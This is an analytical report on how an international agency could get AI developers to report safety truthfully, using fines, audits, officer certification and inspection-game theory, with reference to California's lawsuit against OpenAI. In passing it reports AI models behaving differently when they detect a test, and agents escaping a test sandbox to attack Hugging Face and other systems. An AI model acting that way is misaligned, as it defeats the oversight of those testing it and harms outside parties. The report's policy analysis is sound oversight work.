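# Incentives for Truthful Safety Reporting by AI Developers to an International Agency

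## What an international agency would need to know, and why a developer might not say it

A small number of companies train frontier AI models, the most capable AI systems of their day. These developers also test the models for dangerous abilities, build safeguards against misuse and keep the records of what goes wrong, so governments that want to limit the risks depend on what developers tell them. Some national and regional laws already require developers to report, and since 2025 researchers, political leaders and two of the largest developers have called for an international body. Here, "the agency" means this hypothetical body, and a "safety report" means a developer's statement to it about a model's capabilities, test results, safeguards, internal use and incidents. The agency could check only a fraction of the reports it received, so whether it learned the truth would depend largely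 on whether developers benefited from telling it.

No such agency exists. No multilateral body has technical staff who can examine a laboratory's work, and no shared system carries incident reports across borders (Accascina, *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side*, 2026). In September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway called for a UN institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds. Their appeal drew 22 endorsements, but not from the United States, China, Britain or France, and it creates no agency or binding rules (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). In November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked member states for an AI risk management framework within a year, "backed by independent and credible oversight" (Arab News, *UN chief calls for AI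 risk management framework within a year*). But the White House science adviser told the Security Council that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026).

Proposals differ on what the agency would receive. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a scheme in which an international body would approve or reject a developer's safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system's risks are acceptably low. The developer would probably also submit its plans for training, testing and controlling the system. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends compulsory incident reports and audits of developers' information security and governance. About 400 scientists, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton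 and Yoshua Bengio, asked in October 2026 for a registry of significant security incidents, according to Report.az's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). OpenAI wants an organisation that could make coordinated action possible, "including slowing frontier development when needed", as Gizmodo reported in *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. These differences affect a developer's incentive to be honest, because the more an agency can do with a report, the more a candid one can hurt the developer. A rejected safety case could keep a product off the market, which is more serious than the embarrassment a registry entry may cause.

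An agency could partly solve this problem by collecting models as well as reports. In the summer of 2026, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed that developers share new models with a US-backed standards body up to 30 days before release, as TechCentral reported in *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. Testers who have the model depend less on the developer's claims about what it can do, but they still learn very little about how the company uses its models internally or what has recently gone wrong there.

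### Inside a safety report

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) gives an early inventory of what to report, including training runs, risk assessments, dangerous capabilities, safeguards, and incidents, among them "near misses" in which no harm occurred. For the agency's purposes, a report has five main parts: capability tests, safeguard tests, internal use, incidents, and the argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

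In a capability test, the developer tries to get the model to do something dangerous, such as planning a cyberattack or giving useful help with a biological weapon. The developer knows how many attempts it allowed, which tools it gave the model, whether it trained the model for the task beforehand, and how the other runs came out, but the agency sees only a score. A low score may mean that the model is weak or that the developer didn't try very hard, and some models behave differently when they detect a test. Safeguard tests measure how well refusals, filters and monitoring hold up under attack, but only the developer knows which attacks it left out and whether the safeguards it tested match those in the product customers will use.

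Outsiders probably have the least information about internal use. Developers use models internally for programming and research before any customer has access, and sometimes with no plan to release them, so outsiders have no public product to test. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) points out that reports tied to model releases can miss uses unrelated to developing a particular model, such as ongoing AI research. It proposes reporting on a fixed schedule, with a high-level public version and a more detailed confidential version for regulators or independent evaluators.

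When an incident occurs, the developer holds the logs. Guterres asked for more openness about serious incidents and near misses, as Xinhua reported in *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Near misses are harder to learn about because they leave no victim who might report them. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face, as Biometric Update recounts in *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*, so someone outside OpenAI was in a position to notice. If the agents had stopped just before reaching those systems, the evidence might have existed only in OpenAI's own records.

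Finally, the agency would need to know the developer's argument that the risk is acceptable. The developer knows which objections its staff raised, which assumptions the argument most depends on and how close the decision was. It also knows whether it is doing what it promised. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that the tools for checking this are mostly immature, so an agency that had to act soon might need inspectors to read the developer's code. Even then, the inspectors would establish only that the developer was following its safety case, not that the safety case was sound.

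A developer may have legitimate reasons to withhold information. Disclosing details of internal models can expose a company to theft, copying by rivals and bad publicity, and a full account of a dangerous capability could help someone misuse it. Kolt and colleagues would therefore share details of training only with governments. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a developer is keeping a legitimate secret or an awkward one, so a developer with something to hide can cite these risks as an excuse.

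### Hidden information, hidden action and rules that reward the truth

Economists distinguish hidden information, a fact that only one party knows, such as a test result, from hidden action, conduct that the other party cannot watch, such as the effort put into a test. Fryer, in *The Economics of Regulating AI*, treats this asymmetry as the basic difficulty of regulation in general. The regulator often cannot observe a firm's true costs, motives or daily behaviour, and the firm knows this and behaves strategically.

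Mechanism design is the branch of economics that looks for rules to cope with strategic behaviour. Rules are incentive-compatible when telling the truth is the developer's most profitable choice under them. Designers concentrate on such rules because of the field's central theorem, the revelation principle. Suppose an elaborate procedure of inspections, hearings and deposits produces a good outcome even though every developer acts in its own interest. The agency could produce the same outcome by asking each developer for the facts and promising to do whatever the elaborate procedure would have led to for a developer with those facts that had chosen its best strategy. A developer would gain nothing by lying, because the agency would then base its decision on a strategy suited to different facts. A designer who wants to know what any procedure could achieve therefore need only study the truthful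 ones. The theorem does not guarantee that a good procedure exists, and it assumes that the agency keeps its promise.

For some safety requirements, no rule based on test behaviour can deter every non-compliant provider without also deterring some compliant ones. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) models a regulator who sees only a system's test behaviour and wants providers of non-compliant systems to expect to lose money by entering the market and providers of compliant ones to expect to gain. It proves that rules achieving this exist only if every random mixture of non-compliant systems is also non-compliant (there is a further technical condition). Many sensible-looking requirements fail the mixture condition. Suppose a system may give harmful help in at most 10% of biology trials and at most 10% of cyber trials. Model A scores 16% and 2%, and model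 B scores 2% and 16%, so both fail. A provider that sends each request to A or B with equal probability scores 9% on each test and passes, without having improved either model. The regulator can tighten the rule until the mixture fails, but it will then turn away some honest provider whose single model behaves in the same way.

### Why silence does not give a developer away

In theory, the agency could draw its own conclusions about a developer that kept quiet. Economists have made this argument since the early 1980s and call the process unravelling. Suppose a test grades a model's safeguards from 1 (worst) to 8 (best), every grade is equally likely, and a developer may either publish its certified grade or say nothing. If every developer stays silent, outsiders assume the average, 4.5, so a developer with a 5 or better gains by publishing. Outsiders then conclude that a silent developer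 has a grade between 1 and 4, or 2.5 on average, so developers with a 3 or 4 publish too. That leaves only those with a 1 or 2. Developers with a 2 then publish, and outsiders can infer that any developer still silent has a 1, so every grade is known without a duty to disclose.

This works only if outsiders can verify the grade. Otherwise, a developer with a 1 can claim an 8 without penalty, so outsiders learn nothing from claims and have no reason to think worse of developers that stay silent.

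The unravelling also requires outsiders to know that the developer has a grade to hide. If each developer has an even chance of never having run the test, silence has a possible innocent explanation, and the unravelling stops partway. Of every 16 developers, 8 have no result and would average 4.5 if they had one; 3 have grades of 1, 2 and 3 and keep quiet; the other 5 publish. The silent group averages 42/11, or about 3.8. A developer with a 3 therefore looks better by staying silent, and a developer with a 4 looks slightly better by publishing, so neither gains by switching. The worst grades stay hidden even though every published grade is certified and every outsider reasons perfectly.

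Both conditions are doubtful in frontier AI, because a developer's list of completed tests is itself private and there is little verification. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues argue in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* that disclosure is effective only where the receiving agency has the expertise and capacity to verify what it gets. *The Law of Stop* (2026) lists enforceable rights for outside evaluators to inspect models, safety cases and test protocols among the steps lawmakers have yet to take. The embedded evaluators proposed by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, would work under voluntary contracts. Many safety statements are also too vague to check, which is why Shih, Song and colleagues examine how to turn governance goals into concrete, checkable claims in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026).

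### Four ways for a report to be untrue

Suppose a model gives harmful help with 2% of requests about biological weapons. A developer that has measured this rate but reports 0.1% is lying. One that reports the correct rate for the public version but leaves out a version without safeguards that its staff use every day is misleading by omission. A subtler method is selective testing, in which the developer runs a test of 100 requests five times and submits an accurate report of only the run with the fewest harmful answers. A developer that runs the test once in good faith, sees no harmful answers and reports none has made an honest error.

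Chance alone makes the honest error fairly common. A model with a 2% failure rate gets through 100 independent requests without a failure about 13% of the time (0.98 to the power of 100). A selective tester that runs the test five times gets at least one clean run about 51% of the time. Singh and colleagues point out that any verdict from a finite sample is noisy, and a model that fails on one sample may well pass on another. The agency could therefore receive identical reports from an honest developer and a dishonest one, each accurately describing one clean run. A report is called false if it results from lying, omission or selective testing, and inaccurate if it results from an honest mistake. Penalizing both alike would punish developers that had tested in good faith, and might lead them to test less.

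### A hypothetical example

In an invented example, eight developers each file three safety reports a year, 24 in all, and the agency can afford six audits, which it assigns at random. (Such scarcity is realistic. Even the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) limits challenge inspections, meaning inspections of suspected sites, to 20 a year in any one country.) One developer has a test result that would delay a release and is considering filing a false report.

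| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | audit probability: the chance that the agency audits a given report | 6/24 = 0.25 |
| d | detection probability: the chance that an audit of a false report reveals that it is false | 0.5 |
| G | gain from a false report, here the profit from an earlier release | $200 million |
| F | penalty: what the developer loses if the agency detects and punishes a false report | $1.2 billion |

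The developer keeps G even if the agency catches it, because by then the model has been on sale for months. Its expected penalty is

p × d × F = 0.25 × 0.5 × $1.2 billion = $150 million.

A false report gains the developer $200 million, and the expected penalty is $150 million, so the developer expects to profit by $50 million. The full penalty is six times the gain, but it does not deter the developer, who expects to pay it only one time in eight.

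The developer in this example cares only about expected profit, and its calculation leaves out the harm that the model might do to other people. Real developers also have reputations, employees with consciences and some concern for safety, so the example is a pessimistic baseline.

The rules become incentive-compatible once p × d × F exceeds G. Each mechanism for honest reporting is meant to change one of these numbers: heavier fines raise F, more frequent audits raise p, better auditors and employees who come forward raise d, and taking back the profit from an early release lowers G. With everything else fixed, F would have to rise above $1.6 billion, d would have to rise above two thirds, or G would have to fall below $150 million. Alternatively, two more audits a year would leave the developer exactly indifferent, and a third would make honest reporting more profitable.

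## Penalties for false and misleading safety statements

In theory, raising the fine, F, is the agency's cheapest way to deter false statements, because it requires only a rule change, while raising the probability of detection, p, requires hiring auditors. The economist Gary Becker explained the reasoning in *Crime and Punishment* (1968), in which an offender weighs the gain from an offence against the chance and size of the punishment.

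Let π be the developer's profit if it reports honestly. A developer that files a false report earns π + G if it gets away with it, which happens with probability 1 − pd. If the agency catches it, which happens with probability pd, it earns π + G − F. Its expected profit from the false report is therefore

(1 − pd)(π + G) + pd(π + G − F) = π + G − pdF.

This is less than π when pdF > G, that is, when F > G/(pd). In the running example, the threshold is $1.6 billion, eight times the developer's gain.

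Under the formula, doubling the fine deters as much as doubling the chance of detection. Becker showed that this holds only for an offender who is indifferent to risk. A cautious offender responds more to the size of the fine, and one who likes risk responds more to the chance of being caught. A start-up that must win a race or fail may act more like the offender who likes risk. If so, very large but rarely imposed fines would deter it less than the formula implies.

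Becker also noted that detection uses resources, whereas a fine only moves money from the offender to the state. This seems to favour rare audits and very large fines. With one audit a year instead of six, the agency could in theory get the same deterrence by setting F just above $9.6 billion. In existing AI laws, most legislatures have set fines far below that amount.

### What the law counts as false

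California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, was the first US law to regulate frontier developers, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). It prohibits these developers from making any "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from their frontier models, or about how they manage that risk. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety policy, called a frontier AI framework, and may not mislead anyone about whether they follow it.

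The word "misleading" matters because it can cover selective testing, even when every figure in the report is accurate. But SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as the danger of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. A developer could therefore lie about smaller dangers without breaking this rule.

California's SB 53 does not require the state to prove intent, but it exempts a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". Both conditions must be met, so a developer can still be penalized for a sincere but careless statement. The EU's AI Act has a similar standard. Under Article 101, the European Commission may fine a provider that "intentionally or negligently" breaks the rules for general-purpose models, or that "supplied incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" when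 the Commission asked for it. An accurate answer that leaves out the version without safeguards counts as incomplete. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, was more lenient because it covered only developers that misled "knowingly". The governor and the legislature later reworked it using SB 53 as a model.

A good-faith exception affects deterrence in two opposite ways. Suppose an audit wrongly condemns an honest report with probability e. Honest developers then expect to lose p × e × F, and honesty pays only when

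p(d − e)F > G.

If e is 0.1, the fine needed in the running example rises from $1.6 billion to $2 billion. An exception for good faith helps by lowering e, but it also gives liars a defence, so fewer audits of false reports end in a penalty, which in effect lowers d. If the exception removed all wrongful penalties but cut d from 0.5 to 0.35, the fine needed would rise to about $2.3 billion, and deterrence would be worse than with no exception. If d fell only to 0.45, the fine needed would be about $1.8 billion, and deterrence would improve.

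These probabilities are invented, but they suggest that an exception should depend more on what an auditor can check, such as how many tests the developer ran, than on what its managers believed. A developer that sends a model 149 independent requests and sees no harmful answer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 2%, but 100 such requests would not be enough. An agency could publish the sample size it considers reasonable, and an auditor could check whether the developer met it.

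### How large the fines can be

SB 53 allows a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the Attorney General can seek it, and only from the larger developers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Article 101 of the AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

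| Law | Highest fine | Expected penalty when the chance of detection is one in eight |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | $1 million per violation | $125,000 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | $125,000, then $375,000 |
| AI Act, Article 101 (EU) | 3% of turnover or €15 million | $150 million for a developer with a turnover of $40 billion |

More audits would not make the fines in the two state laws a sufficient deterrent in this example. A developer that stands to gain $200 million would accept a $3 million fine even if it were certain to pay it. Under SB 53, the state would have to prove more than 1,600 separate violations before the maximum penalties exceeded $1.6 billion. SB 53 might still deter small lies, or lies by a developer that cares about the publicity of a lawsuit. A caught developer also loses more than the fine, but F would have to come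 almost entirely from those other losses.

The European ceiling is much higher. For a developer with a turnover of $40 billion, it is $1.2 billion, the figure used for F in the running example. A fine of that size would deter the false report if the chance of detection rose from one in eight to more than one in six. If the developer's turnover were above about $53 billion, the maximum fine would be large enough to deter the false report without more audits.

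But regulators rarely impose the maximum, and the Commission must keep its fines proportionate to the gravity and duration of the offence. EU data-protection law allows fines of up to 4% of turnover, but Ireland's €1.2 billion fine against Meta in 2023, a record at the time, was only about 1% of the company's annual revenue. In the running example, a developer that expects to pay a third of the AI Act's ceiling faces an expected penalty of $50 million, a quarter of its gain.

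Tying the fine to turnover also means that developers can risk very different amounts for the same lie. Alphabet, Google's parent company, has annual revenue of about $400 billion, so its maximum fine would be about $12 billion if the whole group's turnover counts. A start-up with a turnover of $2 billion would risk at most $60 million, but it could gain just as much from the lie, because the gain depends on what an early release is worth.

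### Fines that a developer could not pay

Even if the agency removed the ceiling on fines, it could not collect more than the developer can pay. The legal economist Steven Shavell explained in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that a party that can't pay for all the harm it might cause has too little reason to prevent it, because it can't lose more than its assets. If a developer has $900 million that a court could seize, a $1.6 billion fine deters no more than a $900 million fine, and the expected penalty is only $112.5 million. A high stock-market or private valuation adds little to what a court could collect, since much of a developer's value lies in staff who can leave and in expectations that a scandal could destroy.

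Governments may also hesitate to ruin a company that many others depend on. In 2002 a jury convicted the accounting firm Arthur Andersen of obstructing justice in the Enron case, and the firm collapsed. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later. Prosecutors were then wary of seeking convictions of large companies, although the legal scholar Gabriel Markoff studied convictions from 2001 to 2010 and found no publicly traded company that had failed because of one. Governments would have even more reason to be lenient with a developer whose models run inside hospitals and government departments.

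Confiscating the developer's profit would not be enough by itself to deter false reports. If a court catches one false report in eight and confiscates the $200 million each time, the developer still keeps the money from the other seven. Confiscation adds only $200 million to the penalty F, so the fine on top of it would need to exceed $1.4 billion.

### Making officers sign

If a company has too little money for fines to deter it, another option is to penalize the people who run it. After the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires the chief executive and chief financial officer to certify that, to their knowledge, each quarterly and annual report contains no untrue statement of a material fact. Officers who certify a report that they know does not meet the law's requirements face up to ten years in prison and a $1 million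 fine, or up to 20 years and $5 million if they do so wilfully.

Signing a safety report makes it harder for an executive to claim later that they were unaware of the matter. Executives who must sign also tend to demand written assurances from their subordinates, and these records could make an audit more likely to expose a false report.

The evidence that certification made company reports more honest is mixed. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007) found no significant market reaction when US regulators ordered the largest companies to certify their accounts in the summer of 2002, which suggests that investors learned little from the signatures. Hirtle (2006) looked only at bank holding companies and found that their share prices rose, especially for banks whose finances were hard for outsiders to judge.

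Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys (2008) found that companies increasingly used accounting judgements to make their earnings look better before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, and did so less afterwards. Managers instead began changing the business itself, for example by cutting research spending or offering discounts to bring sales forward. Such decisions can mislead investors just as effectively, even though they are legal and accurately recorded. The closest equivalent for an AI developer would be to stop misreporting test results and start choosing easier tests. The Act also changed audits and internal controls, so nobody can attribute the improvement in accounting to the signatures alone.

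Convictions have also sometimes been hard to win. Richard Scrushy of the hospital company HealthSouth was the first chief executive charged under the certification rule, and a jury acquitted him in 2005 even though several of his finance chiefs had pleaded guilty and testified against him. If Scrushy could plausibly deny knowing about false accounts, the head of an AI developer could more easily deny knowing that a team had repeated a biology test until the result looked good.

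An early version of California's SB 1047, a broad AI safety bill, would have required developers to certify compliance under penalty of perjury. Its sponsor removed the criminal penalty in August 2024 after industry objections, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill the following month. SB 53 contains no such requirement.

### Investors as enforcers

A developer that lies about safety may also deceive the people who buy its shares. US securities law prohibits both private and listed companies from making untrue statements of material fact in connection with the sale of securities. In 2022 the Securities and Exchange Commission charged Boeing with misleading investors about the safety of the 737 MAX after two fatal crashes. Boeing agreed to pay $200 million and its former chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, agreed to pay $1 million, without admitting or denying the findings.

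Investor liability can be much larger than a fine under SB 53, and shareholders can sue without waiting for a regulator. But this liability protects shareholders from losing money rather than the public from an unsafe model. A false report that leads to an early release may enrich shareholders for as long as the falsehood stays secret. A private plaintiff must also show that the company misled investors deliberately or recklessly, and courts usually dismiss claims based on general statements such as "safety is our priority", which they regard as sales talk. A company's lawyers therefore have a reason to prefer such statements.

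### California's case against OpenAI

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. No court has ruled on his allegations, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. Bonta repeated them in his newsletter on 22 November, according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*. The press had apparently reported no further filing by then.

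In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Department of Justice accuses OpenAI of deceiving the public about its testing. The state says that OpenAI promised strict control and constant oversight of experimental models, with robust monitoring and sandboxes (closed test environments) strong enough to contain them. It argues that these assurances were misleading because OpenAI removed safeguards from models in training, broke its own internal policies, and ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. By its own account, OpenAI learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the company has also admitted that it did not monitor its agents in ways that its own researchers considered important. A court will have to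 decide whether OpenAI's assurances were deceptive or only wrong.

The state relies on two general laws. The first, California's Unfair Competition Law, prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. To prove a fraudulent practice, the state need only show that the public was likely to be deceived, and it doesn't have to prove intent. The second is the law of public nuisance, which covers harm to a whole community, and the state claims that OpenAI's testing is such a nuisance. Under these laws, a judge could order OpenAI to change how it tests and to give up profits, remedies that the penalty clause of SB 53 lacks.

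The fine under the Unfair Competition Law is small per violation, but the total can be large because courts have sometimes counted many violations. IBTimes UK gives the fine as $2,500 per violation for each defendant, so the state would need more than 640,000 penalties to pass $1.6 billion. In a case about misleading marketing of surgical mesh, California judges treated individual communications as separate violations, and in 2022 an appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson, at $1,250 each. For a statement seen by millions of users, the method of counting could matter far more than the amount per violation.

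Much of the argument is about what OpenAI told the state. Around the end of September, Attorney General Bonta's office served OpenAI with a subpoena as part of a wider inquiry into security incidents, which the California Department of Justice announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reported that OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company looked forward to providing information. In its complaint, the state says it received "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. It accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details of all the incidents the company knows about. Bonta's office says it can't tell how large the problem is because OpenAI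 hasn't answered its detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*.

In *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, Myrow (2026) reports that OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it has briefed the office several times. The company also says it has found no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack, though the state points to an agent that hacked into an Australian government health statistics portal in June. Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit singles out OpenAI for a problem that every major laboratory has identified. He cited the company's published technical and independent reports, its stronger safeguards, and a framework for recognising when agents depart from instructions.

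OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, which is more than it had disclosed publicly, according to NPR. The count is OpenAI's own and includes incidents other than cyberattacks. Bonta cited it against the company on the day he sued. A developer watching the case could conclude that what it candidly tells a regulator may be used against it.

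Suppose an honest report would expose the developer in the running example to $100 million of liability for the failures it describes. By lying, the developer gains its $200 million and probably avoids the liability. The fine needed to satisfy the deterrence condition then rises from $1.6 billion to $2.3 billion, even if the developer must also pay the $100 million whenever the agency catches it.

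Litigation may also help an agency by raising d. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that the case could produce a fuller account of what happened through discovery, when each side can demand the other's documents. Fifteen other states have told OpenAI to preserve its Hugging Face records. CNA's *California sues OpenAI over AI models’ cyberattacks on Hugging Face, other companies* notes that developers have often revealed such incidents weeks or months late, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. Records that survive until someone asks for them are therefore valuable, but a settlement before trial could keep most of them out of public view.

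The Florida Attorney General's Office accuses OpenAI of falsely assuring users that ChatGPT was safe. According to the National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks*, the state wants a court to bar the company from misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety and from developing new models without guardrails that a third party has approved. Such an order would reduce G, because a developer gains nothing from a false report if it can't release the model anyway.

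### Do heavy penalties make reports vague?

A developer that fears a large fine can have its lawyers write a vague report instead of telling the truth. For example, "We tested the model extensively and believe the remaining risk is acceptable" is hard to prove false. If an audit could expose such a statement as misleading only 5% of the time, F in the running example would have to exceed $16 billion to deter it. Raising the fine from $1.2 billion to $1.6 billion would deter the precise lie, but the vague statement would still be profitable.

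A dispute in February 2026 shows how loose wording in a safety framework can help a developer defend itself against a complaint. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained that OpenAI had broken SB 53 when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as highly capable in cybersecurity, and the group argued that OpenAI's own framework therefore required safeguards against misaligned behaviour, which the company had not put in place. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were meant for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. It said its tests suggested that this model could not, and that it was confident it had complied with the law. Fortune reported at the time that the Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The office does not appear to have announced any action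 on the complaint since.

The difficulty is that both readings may have been sincere. SB 53 penalizes developers that break their own frameworks but lets them write those frameworks themselves, so a developer that makes exact promises takes on more legal risk than one that makes vague promises. A vague promise also makes it easier to claim that a later statement about compliance was reasonable and made in good faith.

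Evidence from finance suggests that legal risk does not always make documents less informative. Karen Nelson and Adam Pritchard (2007) studied the warnings that US companies attach to their forecasts. Meaningful warnings can protect a company from lawsuits. Companies at greater risk of being sued listed more risks, updated them more often and wrote about them more readably. But these companies could gain legal protection by being specific, and a developer may not be as forthcoming when a detailed report can only get it into trouble.

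The agency could prevent much of the vagueness by specifying what a report must contain. For each dangerous capability, it could require the version of the model, the number of requests, the number of harmful answers, every run of the test, including abandoned ones, and the tools the model had. If a developer wrote "extensive testing" instead of the number of requests, a clerk could spot the violation without an audit. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models goes some way towards this by asking developers to include random samples of test inputs and outputs in their reports, so that the Commission can look at the answers behind a score.

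Required fields work best for dangers the agency has already thought of. Before OpenAI's agents set up their own message boards, few people would have included a field for that. The agency would therefore also need an open question about anything else a competent reader would want to know, and vague answers would return there. Developers could also choose an easy test and then fill in every field accurately, much as managers found legal ways to make their earnings look better after 2002. And if a developer reports that it ran a test once when it ran it five times, the number is precise but false, and the agency will find out only if someone checks the logs.

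## Random audits and the inspection game

The deterrence condition treats the audit probability, p, as fixed, but an agency that expects honest reports has little reason to pay for audits. Developers can foresee this and lie once they expect the audits to lapse. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) defines an inspection game as a model of such a situation, in which an inspectorate with limited resources checks whether an operator keeps to agreed rules that it may have an interest in breaking. Quality control is different because defects are accidental, not timed to escape the inspector. The theory began with arms control in the 1960s and has since spread to accounting, insurance and pollution, according to *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002).

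### How the developer and the agency respond to each other

Suppose the agency in the running example can buy as many audits as it likes at $5 million each. A false report does $100 million of harm unless an audit exposes it. The agency doesn't keep the fine, and it must decide whether to audit a report without knowing whether the report is true.

The table compares each outcome with an honest report that nobody audits, in millions of dollars.

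| | The agency audits | The agency does not audit |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful report | Developer 0, agency −5 | Developer 0, agency 0 |
| False report | Developer −400, agency −55 | Developer +200, agency −100 |

The figures for an audited false report are averages, because an audit exposes a false report only half the time. The developer gains 200 and expects to lose half of 1,200. The agency expects to prevent half of the harm and pays 5 for the audit.

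No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the agency audited every report, the developer would tell the truth, and the agency could then save money by not auditing. The developer would then lie, and the agency would want to audit again. In the game's only Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone, the agency chooses at random whether to audit and the developer chooses at random whether to lie.

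If the agency audits with probability p, a false report earns the developer 200 − 600p on average, and a truthful one earns 0. The two are equal when p is one third. If a share q of reports is false, an audit prevents 50q of harm on average and costs 5, so the agency is indifferent when q is one tenth. In symbols, with c for the cost of an audit and B for the benefit of a detection,

p = G/(dF) and q = c/(dB).

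The agency therefore audits one report in three, and one report in ten is false. With 24 reports a year, that means eight audits and an average of 2.4 false reports, of which the audits expose 0.4. The agency faces the same odds whether every developer occasionally lies at random or a few always lie and the rest never do. The original six audits would cover only one report in four, so developers would still gain by lying.

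### Why a heavier fine may not reduce lying

If the fine doubles to $2.4 billion, an audited false report costs the developer $1 billion on average. An audit probability of one in six is then enough to make the developer indifferent between reporting truthfully and falsely. The agency cuts its audits from eight a year to four, and the share of false reports stays at one in ten.

The share of false reports doesn't change because the fine doesn't enter the agency's calculation. An audit still costs $5 million and has the same chance of exposing a lie. If fewer than one report in ten were false, audits would cost more than they were worth, the agency would stop running them, and lying would become safe again. The agency is no better off either. It saves $20 million on the four audits it no longer runs, but it exposes 0.2 fewer false reports a year, a loss equivalent to the same amount.

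The political scientist George Tsebelis raised this result in 1989 as an objection to Becker's reasoning, which holds the chance of detection fixed while the fine rises. Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, describes a "strategic incentive effect", in which each side's incentives alter only the other side's behaviour, so to reduce lying the agency would have to change its own incentives. If an audit cost $2.5 million, only one report in 20 would be false. With the audit cost unchanged, if auditors exposed three quarters of the false reports they examined instead of half, the share would fall to one in 15 and the agency would need fewer audits. Letting the agency keep part of the fine would restore the fine's effect on lying, but would also give the agency a financial interest in finding developers guilty.

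Rauhut (2009) points out in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* that the paradox could explain why many field studies have failed to find that harsher punishment reduces crime. In the laboratory, however, the paradox holds only partly. In *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, Rauhut and Junker (2009) report two experiments in which punishment affected offenders as well as inspectors. They attribute the deterrence to people's limited ability to work out how an opponent will respond. Companies with lawyers and years to study the agency may reason further ahead than laboratory subjects, so the experiments are weak grounds for relying on fines.

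Heavy fines can also weaken enforcement, an effect the basic game leaves out. In *The Impact of Fine Size and Uncertainty on Punishment and Deterrence* (Feess, Schramm and Wohlschlegel, 2014), laboratory subjects decided whether to punish a suspect on uncertain evidence. They punished less often when the fine was high and the evidence poor, because they cared much more about punishing an innocent person than about letting a guilty one go. An agency deciding whether to impose a $2.4 billion fine based on an ambiguous test log might hesitate for the same reason.

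The equilibrium may also be hard to reach. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, derive essentially the same equations for two AI models in training, one that solves problems and one that audits the answers. They find that the models do not generally settle at the equilibrium, and they address this by adjusting the rewards throughout training. An agency bound by a treaty could hardly do the same. Its audits might instead increase after a scandal and decline in the quiet years that follow.

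All this assumes that the developer seeks profit and knows how often the agency audits, and that the agency audits only when it expects the benefit to cover the cost. Adding honest developers doesn't necessarily help. Suppose only one report in 20 comes from a developer that would ever lie. Auditing is worthwhile only if at least one report in ten is false, so the agency never audits, and the few dishonest developers lie every time, whatever the fine.

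### Binding the agency to its audits

The result changes if the agency can commit, before developers report, to an audit probability slightly above one third. In the running example, it could promise to audit nine of the 24 reports, chosen at random. Each report would then have a 37.5% chance of being audited, which is enough to make honesty the developer's best response. The agency would spend $45 million a year on audits. Without commitment, false reports and audits together cost it an average of $240 million.

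The mathematician Michael Maschler analysed this kind of commitment in 1966, and game theorists now call it inspector leadership. It also makes fines useful again, because with a fine of $2.4 billion, the agency could promise five audits instead of nine and developers would still report honestly. In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) prove more generally that higher penalties or cheaper audits can only help a body that commits to its audit rates in advance.

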